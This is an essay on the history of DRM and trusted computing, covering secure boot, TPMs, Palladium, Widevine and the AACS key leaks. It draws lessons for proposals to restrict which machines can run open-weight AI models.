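# Lessons from DRM and Trusted Computing for Controlling What Personal Computers Run

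## How a computer can be made to refuse software

For about thirty years, film studios, console makers, phone companies and lawmakers have tried to limit what computer owners can run or copy. The best-known result is digital rights management (DRM), technology that restricts what a buyer can do with a film, game or other digital work. Trusted computing, a related effort, builds security hardware into ordinary computers so that a remote company can rely on knowing what software they run. Both depend on whether a maker can build a machine that refuses a program or file its owner wants to use, and on how long that refusal will hold.

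Some people now propose restricting which machines can run open-weight AI models. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which are the numbers learned in training, and run them. The developer cannot recall the weights or supervise their use after publishing them, and supporters of restrictions fear that they will be used in cyberattacks or weapons work.

### Why a computer runs anything by default

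A processor fetches an instruction from memory, carries it out and moves on to the next. Each instruction is a number that stands for a small operation, such as adding two values, comparing them or jumping to another place in the program. A spreadsheet and a game use the same add instruction, and instructions don't record who wrote the program or what it is for. So a machine built to run one program will run any other, given enough memory and time.

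Doctorow (2011) argued in *The Coming War on General Computation* that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except one that lawmakers want to ban. Lawmakers may expect this to be possible because a law can ban hands-free phones from cars and leave the cars otherwise intact. Appliances such as games consoles and streaming boxes are complete computers with extra software that keeps the owner from installing other programs. Doctorow, a novelist and campaigner against DRM, calls this extra software spyware, which is unfair to much of it, since a signature check need not monitor anyone. But he is right that the maker has to add the restriction, and that anyone who removes it has a computer that can run any program again.

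To refuse a program, the machine needs a check that runs before the program does, and a rule for the check to apply. The rule may be a blocklist of programs to refuse or an allowlist of the only programs to permit. The hard part is keeping the check in place, because it is itself a program, and an owner who can change programs can change it. A second program could guard the first, but it would need a guard too. Designers solve this by putting the first check to run in the silicon, where nobody can rewrite it.

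### Secure boot

When a rented film streams to a phone, the studio wants the picture to reach the screen without the film becoming a file that the viewer can copy. To achieve this, the studio first needs the phone to run the software its maker shipped, not an altered version that saves every frame.

Secure boot is a start-up process in which each piece of software runs only if its digital signature is valid. The maker computes the signature from the software, using a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one bit of the software has changed.

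Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes how an iPhone checks its software as it starts. When the phone powers on, its main processor first runs the boot ROM, code fixed in the chip during manufacture. The boot ROM contains Apple's public key and uses it to check the signature on the next program, a bootloader named iBoot. If the signature is valid, iBoot runs and checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, in the same way. (Phones with an A9 or older processor run another bootloader between the boot ROM and iBoot.) Once running, the kernel refuses applications that lack an acceptable signature. If a check fails during start-up, the phone stops in a recovery state, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore it to factory settings.

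The boot ROM is the root of trust, the chip or fixed code that a device relies on without checking and from which every other check starts. It is fixed at manufacture, so neither the owner nor Apple can rewrite it, and a flaw in it stays in every phone already sold.

The key in the boot ROM is public, so an attacker who reads it out of the chip still cannot sign software. Signing requires the private key, which Apple keeps. To run software that Apple has not signed, the attacker must find a mistake in the checking code or a way to make the chip skip the check.

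Secure boot can also serve the owner. Apple says that a Mac with Apple's own processors verifies, at start-up, security policies that the machine's authorised users have configured. Who sets the policy determines whether secure boot protects the owner from malicious software or protects a company from the owner.

### Trusted execution environments

Secure boot does not solve the studio's problem of hiding the film's decryption key from the phone's owner. The phone must hold the key to show the film, and a large operating system is a poor place to hide it. A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that shields its code and data from the rest of the machine and from the phone's owner. *Hardware Platform Security for Mobile Devices* (Gunn, Asokan and colleagues, 2022) defines it by three capabilities: it isolates trusted code so that the ordinary operating system can neither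 influence nor observe it, it stores data safely across restarts, and it can show a remote party that these protections exist and what trusted software they cover.

Phone makers built trusted execution environments partly to guard against their own customers. Network operators sold phones below cost in return for a contract and wanted each phone tied to their network, but hackers would unlock a Nokia for a small fee. Operating-system security is not enough against an adversary who owns the hardware and can open it up. Nokia's engineers first planned a separate security chip. Gunn and colleagues recount that the company found this too expensive, so the engineers put an isolated mode inside the main processor instead. Around 2003, the chip company ARM proposed a similar design called TrustZone, which came to account for the great majority of trusted execution environments in phones.

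In the film example, this environment does the decrypting. Google's DRM system, Widevine, runs on some five billion devices, and Patat, Sabt and Fouque (2022) reverse-engineered it to trace its keys in *Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit*. The phone has a secret device key, its root of trust for DRM, which it normally uses only once, to obtain a private key from a provisioning server. When the viewer presses play, the app downloads the encrypted film from one server, and Widevine prepares a request to a separate licence server and signs it with the phone's private key. The licence server replies with the film's key, encrypted so that only this phone can decrypt it. The trusted environment decrypts the key, uses it to decrypt the film, and sends the picture to the screen along a protected path. The app carries the messages between Widevine and the licence server but never has the film's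 key in readable form.

That is how Widevine works at its strongest level. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems for Secure Mobile Content Delivery* (Rafi, Shepherd and Markantonakis, 2023) describes three levels, all of which require secure boot. The weakest, for devices without a trusted environment, runs entirely in ordinary software and relies on obfuscation, which means scrambling the code to make it hard to follow. Widevine supports high-definition video only at the strongest level.

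The caution is sensible because researchers have defeated software-only protection. Patat and colleagues recovered the root of trust of the software-only level on Android despite the obfuscation, and Roudot and Sabt (2025), in *Narrowbeer*, repeatedly used the same licence on different desktop machines. Hardware protection is harder to break, but not impossible. Zhao, whose work Rafi and colleagues summarise, extracted Widevine's device secrets from the trusted environment on a Qualcomm chip.

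### Remote attestation

The licence server can learn little from a genuine phone's signature about what the owner has done to the phone since buying it. In remote attestation, a device also sends a distant party a signed report of the software it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the work among an attester (here the phone), a verifier that evaluates its report, and a relying party that acts on the result. The film's licence server could be both verifier and relying party.

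The phone assembles the report as it starts. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader by taking a fingerprint of its exact contents, and stores the result where the bootloader cannot alter it. The bootloader then measures the kernel. (On PCs, a security chip called the TPM can store these measurements.) The phone signs the measurements with a key that its manufacturer installed, and the verifier compares them with a list of known-good values. The verifier also has to check that the report is recent, or an owner could modify the phone and replay a report from before the change. No earlier code exists to measure the read-only memory, so attestation, like secure boot, has a root of trust, which the verifier accepts on the manufacturer's assurance.

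An altered phone does not start under secure boot, whereas under attestation alone it starts and runs whatever the owner likes, but the licence server does not send it the film. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a bank whose systems refuse to transact with a device that is not known to be in a good state. This gives the bank a lot of leverage, but only over owners who need the account. Attestation identifies software without guaranteeing its quality, so a phone with the approved kernel passes even if that kernel has a security flaw.

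### Revocation

If someone extracts the device key from one phone and posts it online, any computer can pose as that phone and collect film keys. Revocation means cancelling a leaked key so that it no longer works for new content or services. The licence server checks each request against a list of cancelled devices and refuses requests from those devices. According to a March 2023 notice in Axinom's *DRM Announcements*, Widevine revokes individual devices daily and revokes or downgrades whole device series once a month. Patat and colleagues gave the companies the keys they had extracted so that the companies could cancel them.

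Revocation affects only devices that contact a server for new content, so it can't protect a film that someone has already decrypted. Revoking a whole model also cuts off all its honest owners, which gives a streaming service a reason to hesitate. Rafi and colleagues note that many streaming apps continued to support old phones with known weaknesses that could let an attacker extract the keys.

### Four aims that people confuse

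Film protection, console locks, banking checks and limits on chips have different aims, and a lock that serves one aim can be useless for another. People often discuss them together as if they were the same thing.

The studio wants to keep its content secret, but the device must hold the key to play the film. If one unprotected copy leaks, it will play anywhere.

A console maker usually wants to restrict which programs run. The console can do this without storing a secret, as long as its check on programs stays intact. Breaking the check on one console does not by itself unlock others, although someone may be able to turn the method into software that other owners can download.

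A bank can refuse service to modified devices without interfering with the devices themselves. The bank makes the decision on a server that the owner does not control, so it is hard to tamper with, but it constrains the owner only while they want something from that server.

To block a kind of computation, such as mining cryptocurrency or running a certain AI model, the machine would have to recognise from the arithmetic what a program is doing. That is hard because the owner can rewrite the program, and harmless programs may use much the same arithmetic. A signature check helps only if the maker is willing to refuse every unsigned program, including harmless ones. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only to devices that pass attestation. This approach can't control an open-weight model, because its publisher has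 already given everyone the readable file.

### The main kinds of attack

Most breaks follow one of a few routes.

- A software bug lets an attacker take control of a program that the signature check has already approved.
- A leaked key lets an unapproved machine pass for an approved one, or lets anyone decrypt the files that the key protects.
- Fault injection disturbs a chip's power or clock so that it skips or garbles an instruction, for instance the one that rejects a bad signature.
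- Reading signals between chips catches a secret in transit, as in a pay-TV card that Anderson (2020), in *Tamper Resistance*, describes, where one chip sent the picture key to another and pirates tapped the wire.
- Using another machine avoids the lock altogether, whether that machine is an older phone or a computer whose maker never fitted one.

### How to judge a lock

Someone can break nearly any lock, so it is more useful to ask how long the lock lasted before the first break, how much money and effort it takes to repeat the break, what share of users benefit from it, and whether the maker can repair the damage.

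How long a lock must last depends on what it protects. A lock on a live football broadcast is needed only until the match ends, while one on a phone's software has to last as long as the phone.

Breaking a smartcard (a plastic card with a security chip, as used by banks and pay-TV companies) became more expensive and then cheaper. In a 2001 textbook, Anderson wrote that no known technology could make a smartcard resist a skilled and determined attacker. In the 2007 edition, he wrote that the attacker could face a year's delay and a budget of over a million dollars, with no certainty of success. Then the tools improved, and by about 2019 Chinese laboratories were charging 30 cents for each logic gate they reconstructed, or about $30,000 for a typical smartcard chip. Once an attacker understands one card of a type, copying another only requires reading out its memory.

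Anderson thinks the real question for the future is "how to stop attacks scaling". A thief who breaks one bank card can steal from only one account, but pay-TV cards often shared a single secret, so a pirate who broke one could sell hundreds of thousands of clones. Engineers call this property "break once, run everywhere", meaning that once one person defeats the lock, others can benefit without skill or effort. Peter Biddle, who worked on Microsoft's planned security system Palladium, argued in 2002 that a unique key in each machine prevents this, because hacking one machine doesn't expose the secrets on another. Wagner (2002), in *Cryptogram*, replied that it depends on the application. If a record company's program puts the same song on every machine, a copy extracted from one machine can be shared with everyone, even if each machine has a different key.

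Wagner's objection is right, and software spreads a break in much the same way. Schneier reports in *Class Break of TiVoToGo DRM* that hobbyists who had long studied the TiVo video recorder wrote a free program that strips the DRM from its recordings, which other users then only had to run.

Defenders can regain some control after a protection is broken by repairing or replacing it. *Code Renewability for Native Software Protection*, a 2020 paper, recommends that they vary their protections and keep replacing them in the field, so that attackers have to repeat their work and their findings soon lose value. Pay-TV companies tried something similar in the 1990s. They issued cards with spare keys, and when pirate cards appeared, they broadcast a signal that switched legitimate cards to a fresh key. The pirates' customers lost their channels until someone repeated the attack. Anderson credits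 Oliver Kömmerling with defeating the scheme by damaging the chip so that its whole memory could be read, including the keys not yet in use. The companies could still replace the cards, which were cheap, but a phone maker has no such option when a boot ROM is flawed. It can correct the flaw in new models, but phones already sold keep it until people throw them away.

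## Trusted computing on the PC: TCPA, Palladium and the TPM

In the 1990s, a PC's owner could replace any program on it, and a film studio or bank at the other end of a connection could not reliably detect the change. Microsoft, Compaq, IBM, Intel and Hewlett-Packard founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) in October 1999 to write a common standard for hardware that would give PCs a root of trust. The alliance designed the TPM, the security chip that stores keys and records what software a PC has started. The Trusted Computing Group took over the alliance's work in 2003.

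*Trusted Computing* (Hinde, 2004), a master's thesis on the controversy that followed, describes two motives. The first was commercial, as studios wanted to sell films online without losing them to copying. In the late 1990s Microsoft applied for a patent on an operating system built for DRM, and wrote in the application that a computer's legitimate user "can be an adversary of the data or content provider". The second was security. Microsoft was also being criticized for the security of its own products, which worms such as Code Red and Nimda had exploited. One piece of hardware could serve both purposes, because a chip that detects altered software does so whether a virus or the owner altered it.

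The public learned of Microsoft's plan, Palladium, from the issue of *Newsweek* dated 1 July 2002, before the company was ready to announce it. Bill Gates told the magazine that his team had started with music but found email and documents "far more interesting domains". For example, a sender could stop the recipient of an email from printing or forwarding it. Hinde thinks the extension to email and documents explains much of the anger, since many people who put up with DRM on films did not want it on their office email. Microsoft also intended to build Palladium into a coming version of Windows, which made a previously abstract debate urgent.

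### Palladium's four functions

Palladium was to run beside Windows. Existing programs would run as before, while a small separate kernel, the nexus, would run new programs written for the protected side. *Trusted Computing* (Schoen, 2003) describes the four functions that these new programs could use. Schoen was staff technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties group.

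- Isolated memory (Microsoft called it "curtained") shields a protected program's data from other programs and from Windows itself, much as a phone's trusted execution environment does.
- Sealed storage encrypts a file with a key that depends on both the program and the computer. If a virus emails someone's sealed diary to a stranger, the stranger cannot read it. Neither can a rival company's word processor on the same machine.
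- Protected input and output gives a program a private path from the keyboard and to the screen. This defeats software that records passwords as people type them, and it also stops the owner from recording a film as it plays.
- Attestation gives a studio or bank the same kind of signed report that a phone can send. The owner may decline to send it but cannot falsify it.

Schoen thought DRM depended above all on attestation. The other functions protect a film after it arrives, but without attestation the studio's server cannot check whether the player receiving it will obey the restrictions. He also pointed out that nothing in the design required PCs to block unapproved software, though many people believed it did. He worried instead that websites and file servers would reject such software. Microsoft's MSN site had briefly blocked other companies' browsers, and users got in by setting their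 browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Routine attestation would prevent that workaround.

### How the TPM records a start-up

The TPM keeps its record in a set of Platform Configuration Registers. The Linux developer Matthew Garrett, writing as mjg59, in *A short introduction to TPMs*, explains how they work. Each register starts at zero, and software can change it only by "extending" it:

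new value = SHA-1(old value followed by the fingerprint of the next item)

SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint that is impractical to reverse. Newer TPMs also support a stronger hash function. The measuring happens in stages, as on a phone. The PC's firmware, the built-in software that runs first, records itself and the bootloader. The bootloader then records its configuration and the files it reads.

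If an attacker replaces the bootloader, the firmware records the replacement's fingerprint before running it, so the register holds a different value from usual. The replacement can extend the register again, but it has no practical way to find an extension that restores the usual value.

The TPM does not stop the altered software from running. Afterwards, it releases a sealed key only if the registers hold the expected values, and it can sign the recorded values for a remote server. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, relies on sealing, so if the start-up sequence has changed, the TPM withholds the disk key and the owner has to type in a recovery key.

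Legitimate changes to a PC can have the same effect as tampering. Updating the firmware alters one register, and changing a firmware setting may alter another. This is a nuisance for disk encryption and a serious problem for DRM. mjg59 points out that if a studio sealed its keys to an exact start-up sequence, a customer who changed the boot order would lose access to their films, but if it tolerated such changes, an attacker could exploit them.

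A remote server can apply a more flexible policy to the values it receives, but it must first verify that they come from a real TPM. Each chip has a unique endorsement key for this purpose, and the manufacturer can issue a certificate for the key. If every website saw the same key, they could use it to track the PC from site to site, so the designers added an intermediary that would confirm that a chip was real without identifying it. In 2013 no trusted public service did this, and most TPMs had no certificate.

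The record can also include what runs after start-up. Linux can measure every program it runs, but scripts are harder to cover because an approved interpreter will run an unapproved script. An approved program could likewise load an AI model's weights, so the system would have to measure data files as well as programs.

### Anderson's predictions

The most widely read attack on these plans came from Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge. He first made his case in July 2002 in *Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions*, then revised and expanded it in *‘Trusted Computing’ Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003). He made several predictions specific enough to check.

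- Companies and courts would censor files remotely. Programs would download blacklists and refuse to open, or would delete, the files on them. Police would start with child pornography or a sabotage manual, and people suing for libel or copyright infringement would follow.
- Software companies would lock in their customers. A law firm holding protected documents from a thousand clients would need a digital certificate from each one before it could move to another word processor.
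- Owners would lose control in practice while keeping an off switch. Without the chip's keys they could not open their files or use their bank accounts, and by 2008 the cost of switching it off might be "simply intolerable".
- Trusted PCs everywhere would reject documents made with a pirated copy of Microsoft Office.
- Linux would remain free to modify, but a modified version would need a certificate, probably a paid one, to work with trusted services.
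- The chip would move inside the main processor, where it would be much harder to attack.
- Cheating at computer games could become more difficult.

### IBM's rebuttal and the owner override

David Safford of IBM Research replied in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002) that Anderson had treated the TPM, Palladium and DRM as one thing. The paper, which gives Safford's own views and not necessarily IBM's, describes the TPM as a chip that protects keys and records start-up measurements. It describes Palladium as a separate Microsoft project that needed changes to the processor and to Windows, and DRM as one application that someone might build on either. Safford called DRM "stupid" because he thought it could never work.

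In his first version, Anderson described the chip as taking control when the PC started, checking the hardware against an approved list and using serial numbers to look for pirated software. Safford, who had tested a TPM under both Windows and Linux, answered that the chip executes nothing and only responds to requests. The specification contained no approved list and no list of revoked serial numbers. Its designers also had not tried to protect the chip from an owner with laboratory equipment, although DRM would have required that protection.

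Safford was right about the specification. Anderson's 2003 version describes the chip as a passive component that stores a fingerprint of the machine's state, though it presents this as a design change and assigns the list-checking to Palladium's nexus. But Safford's reply does not resolve the worry about attestation. He compared blaming trusted computing for DRM to banning encryption because terrorists use it, but encryption does not let a distant company verify which programs someone is running and refuse them service if it doesn't approve.

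Schoen wanted to keep the chip and remove that power. His proposal, Owner Override, would let a person physically at the machine with the owner's credentials make the TPM report any register values they chose. A virus could not do this, so a bank could still detect tampering that the customer didn't know about, though it could no longer detect changes the customer had made on purpose. Employers would keep their control over office PCs because they own them.

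He admitted that the override would rule out some uses, including preventing cheating in online games, but thought it was worth the loss. A legal commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2003) compared the override with a law on the misuse of attestation and reached no conclusion about which was better. It suggested that lawyers would probably prefer the law and technologists the override. According to Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, companies in the Trusted Computing Group had resisted the idea when the EFF raised it. The group never adopted it.

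### The end of Palladium

Microsoft renamed Palladium the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB) in January 2003. The company demonstrated the system that year, mostly in software emulation because little of the hardware existed, and gave developers preview code in October. By March 2004, the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2004) was warning of uncertain customer demand for a system that required both new PCs and new programs.

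In May 2004, CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* reported that Microsoft was abandoning the project because customers and software companies did not want to rewrite their applications. Microsoft denied this within days. Fisher (2004), in *Microsoft Modifying Palladium*, quotes the product manager, Mario Juarez, saying that the company was only revising the design. But Juarez gave the same reason for the change: "We initially required a lot of application rewrite."

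The denial was true for a while. In 2005 Microsoft cut the plan down to BitLocker, the part it could ship with Windows Vista. The nexus and its protected programs never reached customers. BitLocker was a way to keep a thief from reading the data on a stolen laptop, which is much closer to Safford's account of the chip than to Anderson's.

### How the predictions turned out

| Anderson's prediction | What happened |
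| --- | --- |
| Remote censorship of files | No TPM-based blacklist came into general use on PCs. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles, but it needed no TPM to do so. |
| Documents locked to one company's software | Businesses can restrict their own documents, but rival word processors still open ordinary Word files. |
| Switching off the chip intolerable by 2008 | Wrong on the date. Many new PCs still had no TPM in 2013, though Windows 11 has required one since 2021. |
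| Trusted PCs reject files from pirated software | This did not happen. Software companies turned to online activation and subscriptions. |
| Modified Linux needs a certificate | Linux runs without one and can use the TPM. Starting it under Secure Boot usually involves a Microsoft signature. |
| The chip moves into the processor | Correct. Intel, AMD and Qualcomm have all built TPMs that run inside the main processor. |
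| Cheating at games becomes harder | Game companies now use the TPM for this, with some success. |

Anderson also expected that well-funded attackers could still break the chip. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky announced that, after six months' work, he had extracted secrets from a TPM by placing a probe on its internal wiring. Each TPM has its own keys, so extracting the secrets from one did not expose those in others.

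Most of the other predictions depended on the prediction that trusted computing would bring DRM to the PC. DRM did come to the PC, but not through the TPM. The Free Software Foundation claimed that the major streaming services use the TPM to decrypt video. Garrett (2025) replied in *The GPU, not the TPM, is the root of hardware DRM* that the graphics processor does this. A TPM is far too slow to decrypt video; on the laptop that mjg59 tested in 2013, loading a key and decrypting five bytes took a second and a half.

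Richard Stallman, the foundation's founder, had been among the fiercest critics in 2002, when he called the project "treacherous computing". In a 2015 postscript to *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, he conceded that the TPM had been "a total failure" as a platform for DRM and that the chips then on sale were not dangerous. By 2022 he had changed his mind again, because TPM 2.0 supported attestation. But his examples of attestation in use were banking apps that reject modified Android phones.

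### Secure Boot, Linux and Windows RT

PC makers added secure boot as a firmware feature called Secure Boot, separate from the TPM. The firmware checks signatures on boot software against the keys it holds, so those keys determine which operating systems can start. On most PCs, they include Microsoft's.

Microsoft signs a small bootloader called shim, which then checks the Linux distributor's own signature. Distributors therefore don't have to ask every PC maker to install their keys, and Linux starts on a new PC without any change of settings, but it depends on a competitor's approval. The owner of an ordinary Intel or AMD machine can usually avoid this dependence by turning Secure Boot off or installing other keys.

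In Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing*, Doctorow calls the result "lockdown" if the maker picks the trusted keys and "certainty" if the owner does.

Microsoft chose to lock down Windows RT, a version of Windows for tablets with ARM processors that went on sale in 2012. Owners could not turn Secure Boot off, so they could not install another operating system, and they could add programs only from Microsoft's store. In 2016 two researchers revealed that a Secure Boot policy, a signed file of settings that Microsoft had made for testing, had leaked. The policy made Windows' own boot manager accept software without Microsoft's signature. The file's signature was genuine, so nobody had needed to steal Microsoft's private key or break the cryptography.

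Microsoft issued patches, but it was hard to revoke every older boot manager that would accept the file without also disabling people's installation discs and backups. The leak gave owners of ordinary PCs little they did not already have. On the tablets, it removed a restriction that had lasted about four years, but Microsoft had already given up on Windows RT by then.

### Windows 11 and games that check the PC

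Windows 11, released in October 2021, officially requires a TPM 2.0. The requirement concerns which machines may install Windows and does not limit the programs that people then run. Its larger effect is on the installed base, since a software company can now expect most newer Windows PCs to have the chip. (China is a partial exception. It reportedly bans foreign TPMs, and PCs with its own Hengzhi chip have had trouble installing Windows 11.)

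Game publishers use Secure Boot and the TPM to combat cheating. *Battlefield 6* and *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, both from 2025, require PC players to have them switched on. Cheats often load before the game's own defences, at a low enough level of the system to escape detection. Secure Boot makes it harder to load such software at start-up, and a TPM's signed report can give the publisher's server evidence of what software loaded at start-up.

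There is little public detail on how publishers use the reports. *Yes for DRM* (excors, 2025), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, gives one account of the shooter *Valorant*. Some cheats imitate a TPM and send replies that look legitimate, and attestation exposes them because the imitation has no genuine key. But the commenter thinks the game mainly uses the chip as an identity that is hard to fake, so that a banned player can't return with a new account. Players can get round this by fitting a separate TPM chip and replacing it after each ban. If so, evading a ban costs money each time, which is useful to a publisher even if some players still do it.

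Schoen was prepared to give up this use. It is also a narrow form of control, because players who fail the check can't join the match but can still run the cheat and everything else on their PC.

### Why the chip spread and the control did not

Loud public opposition put Microsoft on the defensive. The company promised not to build "policing functions" into PCs and aimed the first version of NGSCB at businesses. But it was still distributing code to developers more than a year after the outcry began, and the Trusted Computing Group kept attestation without the override that critics wanted. There is little sign that the protest ended the project, though it may have narrowed it.

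Compatibility hurt Palladium more, because Microsoft had promised that old programs would keep running and Palladium therefore could not restrict them. Stallman noted that viruses would keep running too. Only rewritten programs gained any protection, and software companies had little reason to rewrite theirs for hardware that few customers owned. Windows RT avoided this problem by dropping old desktop programs, but it sold poorly.

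The chip survived because business customers had uses for it. A company that owns ten thousand laptops wants the data on a stolen one to be unreadable, and may want only its own machines to connect to its network. The TPM can do both, and when an update changes the registers, the company's technicians can supply the recovery key. None of these uses conflicts with the owner's interests, and IBM could sell the chip in ThinkPads from 2002 without waiting for Palladium or the film studios.

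Demand for checking other people's PCs was much weaker. Safford mentioned in 2002 that IBM had never recorded its chips' endorsement keys because no customer had asked. IBM would have needed those records to vouch for the chips to outsiders. A streaming service that insisted on attestation in 2013 would have turned away a large share of its audience, and it had other ways to protect its films. Along with compatibility, weak demand seems the best explanation of why the controls Anderson feared did not arrive. It is also the explanation that has weakened the most over time, because Windows 11 has brought the chip to a mass audience and game publishers have found a reason to ask for it.

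## The leaked keys of Blu-ray and HDCP

While Microsoft was preparing Palladium in 2002, four of its engineers concluded that no lock would keep popular films and music away from people who hadn't paid for them. Peter Biddle of the Palladium team was one of them. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for every way in which people pass copies around, from lending a friend a disc to joining a file-sharing network. (The word now usually means hidden parts of the internet.)

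"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" assumes that some users will always be able to get a widely sold work in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and it interests them, and that fast connections link those people. If all three are true, copy protection has to stop every attacker, because once one person makes a copy, everyone else can download an ordinary file without any skill.

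The speed of sharing can therefore matter more than the strength of the DRM. Even sophisticated DRM would be useless if a copy instantly reached everyone who wanted it, while weak DRM would work well if people shared only within small, isolated groups, because each group would need its own expert to break it. In 2002 songs already spread easily, but most file-sharers still had dial-up modems, and Biddle and colleagues thought only very determined or thrifty people would download a film they could rent for a few dollars. They expected broadband to make sharing easier.

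The engineers called a lock weak if it was "break-once, break everywhere", their version of "break once, run everywhere". Biddle's remedy was to give each machine a separate key, which keeps a break on one machine from spreading to others. But as Wagner objected, a film copied from the broken machine can still spread.

They thought a shop would probably earn more by selling unprotected files, which was awkward advice for a company that was building DRM. A song with restrictions is less useful than the free copy, so stronger protection can drive customers away.

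The Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypted DVDs, was a weak form of copy protection. In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, which decrypted the discs on a PC without a licence. The code spread through websites and newsgroups and appeared on T-shirts, although an American law, the DMCA, banned such tools. The studios couldn't change the encryption without leaving the DVD players already in people's homes unable to play new discs. DVDs still sold far better than the industry had expected.

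### How AACS excludes a broken player

The next system, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS), appeared in 2005 and protected both Blu-ray and its rival, HD DVD. Its designers assumed that keys would leak. A title key decrypts each film, and the disc carries this key in encrypted form. A player uses its own secret device keys to calculate a processing key, which unlocks a media key on the disc. The player needs the media key to decrypt the title key.

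If someone extracts a player's device keys, the licensing body, AACS LA, can use a tree structure to stop those keys from leading to the title key on new discs.

In a tree with eight players at the tips of its branches, for example, the trunk divides into a left half (players 1 to 4) and a right half (players 5 to 8). Each half divides into two pairs, and each pair into single players. AACS LA picks a secret number for the trunk and puts it through a one-way function to get a number for each half, then does the same for the pairs and the single players. Anyone who has the number for a branch can calculate the numbers for everything growing from it, but can't work back towards the trunk.

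Player 3 receives the numbers for the branches beside its own path: the right half, the pair 1–2 and player 4. From these it can calculate every other player's number, but not its own. The other seven players can all calculate player 3's number. So if someone publishes player 3's keys, AACS LA locks the media key on new discs with a key made from player 3's number, and only the other seven players can open those discs.

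To exclude several players, AACS LA also treats each branch as a smaller tree with its own secret. It can then put two locked copies of the media key on a disc, one for the left half without player 3 and one for the right half without player 6. Each player in this example stores six numbers, while real players stored 253, enough for a tree of about four million players. In a 2007 talk on the scheme at the Chaos Computer Club's hacker congress, Peter Eckersley of the EFF said that a disc would need an average of 1.25 locked copies per excluded player.

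This is an efficient way to revoke keys, but it changes nothing on discs that people have already bought. AACS LA also has to find out which keys have leaked. Edward Felten and Alex Halderman, Princeton computer scientists who followed the contest on their centre's blog, thought this would be a serious problem. CITP Blog's *AACS* explains that an attacker who publishes a player's device keys shows AACS LA which ones to cancel, so it is safer for the attacker to keep them secret and publish only the title keys of individual films.

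AACS also included a defense against this, called traitor tracing. A disc can carry slightly different versions of some scenes, and each player can decrypt only one version of any given scene. The differences may be as small as a twinkle in a character's eye. By comparing a pirated copy with the possible versions, AACS LA could narrow down which player had decrypted it. But the first discs did not use the feature.

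### Keys from software players

The least secure players were programs for ordinary PCs, because a player must hold the title key in memory while the film runs, and the owner of a PC can inspect that memory. Dedicated players were harder to break into. Eckersley added that dedicated players relied on extra data that PC drives did not read from the disc, so their keys would not work in a copying program on a PC.

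In December 2006, a hacker using the name muslix64 released BackupHDDVD. According to CITP Blog's *AACS Decryption Code Released*, the program decrypted HD DVDs and would have been easy to adapt to Blu-ray. Users had to supply each film's title key, so websites began collecting them. A key was only 16 bytes long and quick to download, but it decrypted only one film.

In February 2007, arnezami, a member of the Doom9 forum, extracted a processing key from a software player that opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc then on sale. CITP Blog attributed this to a quirk in how AACS LA had chosen the processing keys for the first discs. *AACS Device Key Found* (henrypijames, 2007) reported that another member found the device key of WinDVD 8, a popular player, later that month.

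The processing key was a 16-byte number beginning with "09 F9", short enough to repeat easily. AACS LA's demands that websites remove it made it famous, and people posted it in many more places, including the news site Digg, where users kept reposting it after the site deleted it.

Revocation had more effect. Software companies issued new versions of their players with fresh keys, and AACS LA excluded the old keys from discs due out on 22 May. Customers who got the new discs a few days early found that the leaked keys did not work on them.

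By then SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, had updated its program to copy them. CITP Blog's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) concluded that SlySoft had extracted a key from a different player and withheld it until AACS LA cancelled the others. HITBSecNews' *Latest AACS revision defeated a week before release* (2007) said people had tested the program on early copies of the *Matrix* trilogy. By the end of the month, hackers had also published a processing key for the new discs.

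AACS LA was slow to revoke keys partly because of its own contracts. According to *AACS LA talks about cracked keys*, it could revoke a key overnight, but its licence generally gave manufacturers 90 days' notice. They needed the time to fix their players and get the update to customers, who would otherwise buy discs that didn't play. Even without the notice period, pressing discs and shipping them to shops would have taken several weeks.

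An attacker could use those weeks to extract the next key. In CITP Blog's *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated*, the Princeton researchers treated the attackers' reaction time as the most important number and guessed that it was about three weeks. If hackers could extract a new key within a few weeks, AACS LA would gain little by cancelling the old one.

Unlike CSS, AACS prevented anyone from writing a copying program that would work on all future discs without updates. SlySoft could therefore make a business of selling a regularly updated program, while hobbyists had more work to do. AACS did little to stop pirated downloads, because a pirate group needs to decrypt a film only once. Eckersley concluded in December 2007 that AACS would not stop large-scale piracy but was "a powerful platform control tool".

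### Ultra HD discs and SGX

For Ultra HD (4K) discs, the industry tried to stop software players from being a weak point. It kept the specification of the new system, AACS2, secret and required PCs to have SGX, Intel's trusted execution environment, which runs code in a protected area called an enclave. According to *Full AACSess*, a Chaos Computer Club talk announcement, playing a legitimately bought disc required CyberLink's PowerDVD, Windows 10 and an Intel processor from the seventh to tenth generations.

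PowerDVD also shipped without disc keys, so an attacker who took the program apart on an ordinary PC would find none to extract. CyberLink's server sent the keys only after the program's enclave used remote attestation to show that it was genuine and running inside SGX.

*SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how academic researchers defeated this arrangement by attacking SGX. They extracted the keys that an older Intel processor used to sign its attestation reports. The processor lacked the fix for Foreshadow, a known flaw that lets an attacker read secrets out of SGX. The researchers used these signing keys to sign a false report that a program was running inside SGX. CyberLink's server accepted the report and sent the AACS2 keys, and the researchers then played an Ultra HD disc on a Linux computer without SGX.

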